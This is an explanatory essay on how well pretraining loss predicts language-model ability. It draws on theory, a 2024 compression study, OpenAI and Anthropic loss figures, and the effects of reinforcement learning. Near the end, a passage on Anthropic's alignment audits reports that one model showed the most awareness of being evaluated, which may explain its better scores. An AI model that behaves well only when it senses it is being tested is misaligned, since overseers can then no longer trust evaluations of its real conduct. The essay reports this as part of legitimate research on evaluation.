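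This follows from the definition of causal states. If all histories in each causal state have the same answer, any summary sufficient for predicting the whole future determines that answer. If histories in the same causal state have different answers, a minimal summary doesn't preserve the answer, so a model can answer correctly only by storing more than prediction needs or, in a transformer, by looking back at earlier tokens.

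Many tasks fall between these extremes. A reviewer's verdict on a film affects most of the later sentences in the review. A mistake in the third line of a proof may affect only one token several pages later, so missing the mistake adds almost nothing to the average loss. Even when the state determines the answer, the answer may be hard to extract, as the force was in the model of planetary orbits.

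### What accurate prediction guarantees

*Learning Representations through Token Prediction* proves several results of this kind for an idealised model that predicts tokens from a context vector and one embedding per token. The paper mostly assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

The central result gives the exact form of the link, described earlier, between two tokens' embeddings and the contexts in which they occur. Let D be the squared distance between the embeddings, and let Γ be the squared Hellinger distance between the two distributions of contexts, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Then, under some regularity conditions,

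√(1 − e^(−cD)) − √(ε/p) ≤ √Γ ≤ √(1 − e^(−CD)) + √(ε/p)

Here ε is the model's average prediction error, p is the frequency of the rarer token, and c and C are constants that depend on the model. If ε is much smaller than p, tokens have nearby embeddings exactly when they occur in similar contexts. If ε is larger than p, the left side is below 0 and the right side is above 1, so the inequality holds for any embeddings. For a token that makes up a thousandth of the text, the inequality therefore constrains the embeddings only if the average error is below a thousandth.

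The paper derives guarantees for three further tasks. The first is clustering, where it bounds the share of tokens that a standard algorithm puts in the wrong group based on their embeddings.

A linear probe's avoidable classification error has two parts, one from pretraining and one from the limited number of labelled examples. More labelled examples reduce only the second part. The first part is small only if a weighted sum of the context vector's coordinates approximates the evidence for each class, so the guarantee depends on the task as well as the model.

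The result for text generation is about training after pretraining. A model with low prediction error must give most of its probability to plausible tokens. If 20 of the 200,000 tokens in a vocabulary are plausible at some point in a text, training that starts from the pretrained model effectively chooses among 20 options there instead of 200,000. This shrinks one term in the bound on how far the trained model's reward falls short of the best possible, from the logarithm of 200,000 (17.6 bits) to the logarithm of 20 (4.3 bits).

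### Thirty-one models near a straight line

In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested how prediction relates to ability in 31 open models (19 general-purpose, nine specialised in code and three in mathematics). They ran the models on 12 benchmarks covering knowledge and common sense, coding, and mathematical reasoning. For each area, they also measured how well the models compressed matching text: web pages, code from GitHub, or mathematics papers. They used the newest text available, from the second half of 2023, so that the models were unlikely to have seen it in training.

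Models divide text into tokens differently, so the researchers measured bits per character instead of bits per token. They also gave every model the same 1,900-token context, because a longer context makes prediction easier but would not have helped on these short benchmarks.

In each area, models that needed fewer bits per character had higher average benchmark scores. The relation was almost linear, with a correlation of about −0.95. Conklin and colleagues found a much weaker correlation, 0.52, for their measure of compression inside the model.

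The correlation doesn't show that better compression causes higher scores. Larger models trained on more data tend to improve on both. A model trained mainly on code will compress code better and write better programs, because both depend on the same data. The 31 models, like Conklin and colleagues' 47, are not independent cases. Huang and colleagues chose only well-trained models because weaker ones have noisy scores, so the result doesn't extend to the stage at which an ability first appears.

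They also tested mainly base models, partly because many people believed at the time that later training hardly changes a model's intelligence. OpenAI's reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, soon made that belief hard to defend.

### OpenAI's loss figures

In November 2026, Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's base models on a held-out sample of the company's own code. Pachocki proposed this measure as a basis for shared safety standards. Private code is useful for this because a model can't have memorised text that was never published. OpenAI staff joke that a model is its loss on that code, and *GPT 4.5*, notes on a discussion among staff, quotes one of them calling the internal codebase "a very good held out".

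GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model from November.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that these figures use natural logarithms. A loss of 0.99 means the model gave the correct token a geometric mean probability of 37%, and a loss of 0.761 means 47%. If both models used the same tokens, GPT-6.2 Astra would need 23% fewer bits than GPT-3.5 to encode the code.

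According to overfeed.news, Pachocki wrote that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and that further transformative abilities should appear between about 0.68 and 0.70. But newer models had also received more and better training after pretraining, so the abilities can't be credited to the lower loss alone. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

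Cotra and Denain, of the evaluation organisation METR, got their sevenfold acceleration by fitting two straight lines to the published figures, which excluded the unreleased model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Other ways of fitting the trend give ratios between about four and ten, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

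The ratio depends heavily on how little improvement came before the steep fall. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but Mowshowitz observes that GPT-5.2 was hardly better than GPT-4 almost three years later. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research and spare computing power at once. gw treats this as the default explanation, and it implies that much of the steep fall was catching up.

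Mowshowitz also reports a concern that the figures may not correct for GPT-4o's new tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Suppose a file contains 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.91 per token, for a total of 910. A tokenizer that divides the same file into 950 tokens raises the average to 0.96, even if the model predicts the file equally well. If OpenAI's newer tokenizer uses fewer tokens for code, an uncorrected change would have hidden progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It couldn't explain a later fall in loss between models that share a tokenizer. Measuring loss in bits per character would avoid the problem.

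OpenAI also acknowledges that the held-out sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out. Anthropic's loss on its own data is a partial check. According to a METR update that Techkoll describes, this loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly.

A later model reached 0.732 on the same code, so GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 includes at least 0.029 of avoidable error, apart from sampling noise. With that much error, the transfer theorem gives no useful guarantee about the embedding of any token that makes up less than about 3% of the text, which is nearly the whole vocabulary. Those embeddings may still be good, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

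### Equal loss, unequal scores

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results.

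Anthropic published its own loss figures alongside scores on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The table shows some of the figures, as 机器之心 reports them.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
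| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Each company measured loss on its own code, so losses can be compared only within a company, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) points out. Anthropic also tested its own models in their best internal configurations but OpenAI's models in their public configurations.

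o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, though its loss was nearly the same. GPT-4.5 predicted the code better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning.

The three Sonnet models had the same loss to three decimal places, but their scores rose by 10.5 points. The first increase, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to its October 2024 successor, widely known as 3.6, may be noise. In the public version of the index, Epoch AI gives 3.5 a score of 130.00 and 3.6 a score of 134.29, with a range of 129.85 to 138.73 that includes the earlier model's score. The increase from 3.6 to 3.7 was more than twice as large.

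Lower loss still accompanies greater ability over longer periods. 机器之心 reports both figures for seven Claude models from June to November 2026, which give a correlation of −0.95, the same as in the 2024 study. But Anthropic was presumably also improving its reinforcement learning over those months, and any two quantities that improve steadily will correlate. Individual models also depart from the trend. An internal model from August had a loss of 0.238, almost the same as Fable 5.2's, but scored 3.6 points lower.

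Loss and capability scores also began improving faster at different times. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that the capability scores of OpenAI's models began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat at that time. Anthropic's scores sped up similarly only in late 2025. Techkoll reports that METR found no matching change in either the Epoch index or its own when OpenAI's loss began to fall steeply in early 2026.

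Three METR researchers offer a hypothesis to explain this in a research note of 5 December. They suggest that models also differ in how effectively they use additional output tokens. This skill can affect scores on both indices, which let models write at length before answering, but pretraining loss doesn't measure it. Pachocki likewise acknowledges that writing out intermediate steps doesn't reduce perplexity. Another possible explanation is that neither loss nor the indices have natural units, so a faster fall in loss need not produce a faster rise in index scores.

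### What reinforcement learning adds

In reinforcement learning for reasoning, the model attempts many problems whose answers a program can check. Training then raises the probability of the token sequences that led to correct answers. A common idealisation maximises the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the pretrained model. The best solution is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(y)/β)

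where x is the problem, y is a complete attempt including any reasoning, r(y) is its reward, π₀ is the pretrained model and π is the trained one.

Suppose a correct attempt has a reward of 1, any other attempt has a reward of 0, and β is 0.1. Training multiplies each correct attempt's weight by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A model that solved a problem once in 1,000 attempts before training now solves it 96% of the time, but one that solved it once in a billion attempts still succeeds only about twice in 100,000 attempts.

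This fits Raschka's reading, in which pretraining gives a model knowledge and later training lets the model access it. Careful step-by-step working is probably much rarer in ordinary text than plain statements of results, so a base model that predicts text well will seldom reason carefully by itself, even if it can. Reinforcement learning can make careful reasoning common without changing the pretraining loss, because developers measure that loss on the base model.

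However, later training may do more than provide "access". The formula describes the optimum for a fixed starting model, but every update changes weights that the model uses for all problems. Success on easy problems can make the model more likely to solve harder ones, which then provide new rewards. Over many rounds, a model could learn behaviour that its pretrained version almost never produced. The two stages can also overlap. According to 机器之心, Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining loss might lead companies to move next-token prediction into the reinforcement-learning stage.

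Testing Raschka's reading properly would require two sets of experiments, one that varies the later training of a single base model and one that gives different base models the same later training. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 come close to the first design, though their nearly equal loss doesn't prove that they share a base model. Reinforcement learning also wasn't the only change. Epoch AI notes that heavier reinforcement learning, more computation when answering, and reasoning tokens all arrived within a few months.

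Epoch AI looked for an acceleration around that time in four measures and found none in the one based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning may not have focused on such conditions. If later training only unlocked a general ability already present in the base model, we would expect faster progress there too. The result is therefore weak evidence that later training also teaches skills specific to the settings in which the model is trained.

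Anthropic's alignment tests provide some evidence for the second design. Four models went through later training in the same batch, and an automated audit scored their misaligned behaviour (lower is better). According to 机器之心, the scores fell as the base models became larger and stronger, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. One would expect this if a better base model generalises further from the same training. Kaplan considers the evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being evaluated, which may be why it behaved better.

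### Base models with the same loss

Even before reinforcement learning, models with equal pretraining loss can differ in ability. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained models on simplified data until they reached the lowest possible loss. Training for longer, using a larger model, or changing the training algorithm could each still change performance on other tasks, while the loss stayed the same.

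Performance correlated with flatness, which measures how little the loss rises when the weights change slightly. Liu, Xie and colleagues proved that ordinary training on small random batches favours flatter solutions. Which of several equally good predictors a model becomes therefore depends on the training process. Next-latent prediction also suggests that ability depends on more than loss, since it slightly improved average benchmark accuracy despite a higher loss.

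A developer can also change the loss without changing the finished model's ability much. According to 机器之心, Kaplan describes several ways to do this, including changing the schedule for reducing the learning rate at the end of training, adding training objectives, and testing on data in an unfamiliar format.

Equal loss is harder to interpret with real text than in these simplified experiments. Models at the lowest possible loss all make the same predictions, so any difference in ability must come from how they represent or compute those predictions. But two language models with an average loss of 0.9 are both well above the minimum, and they may reach that average with different errors. One might be better at predicting variable names and the other at predicting the result of a calculation.
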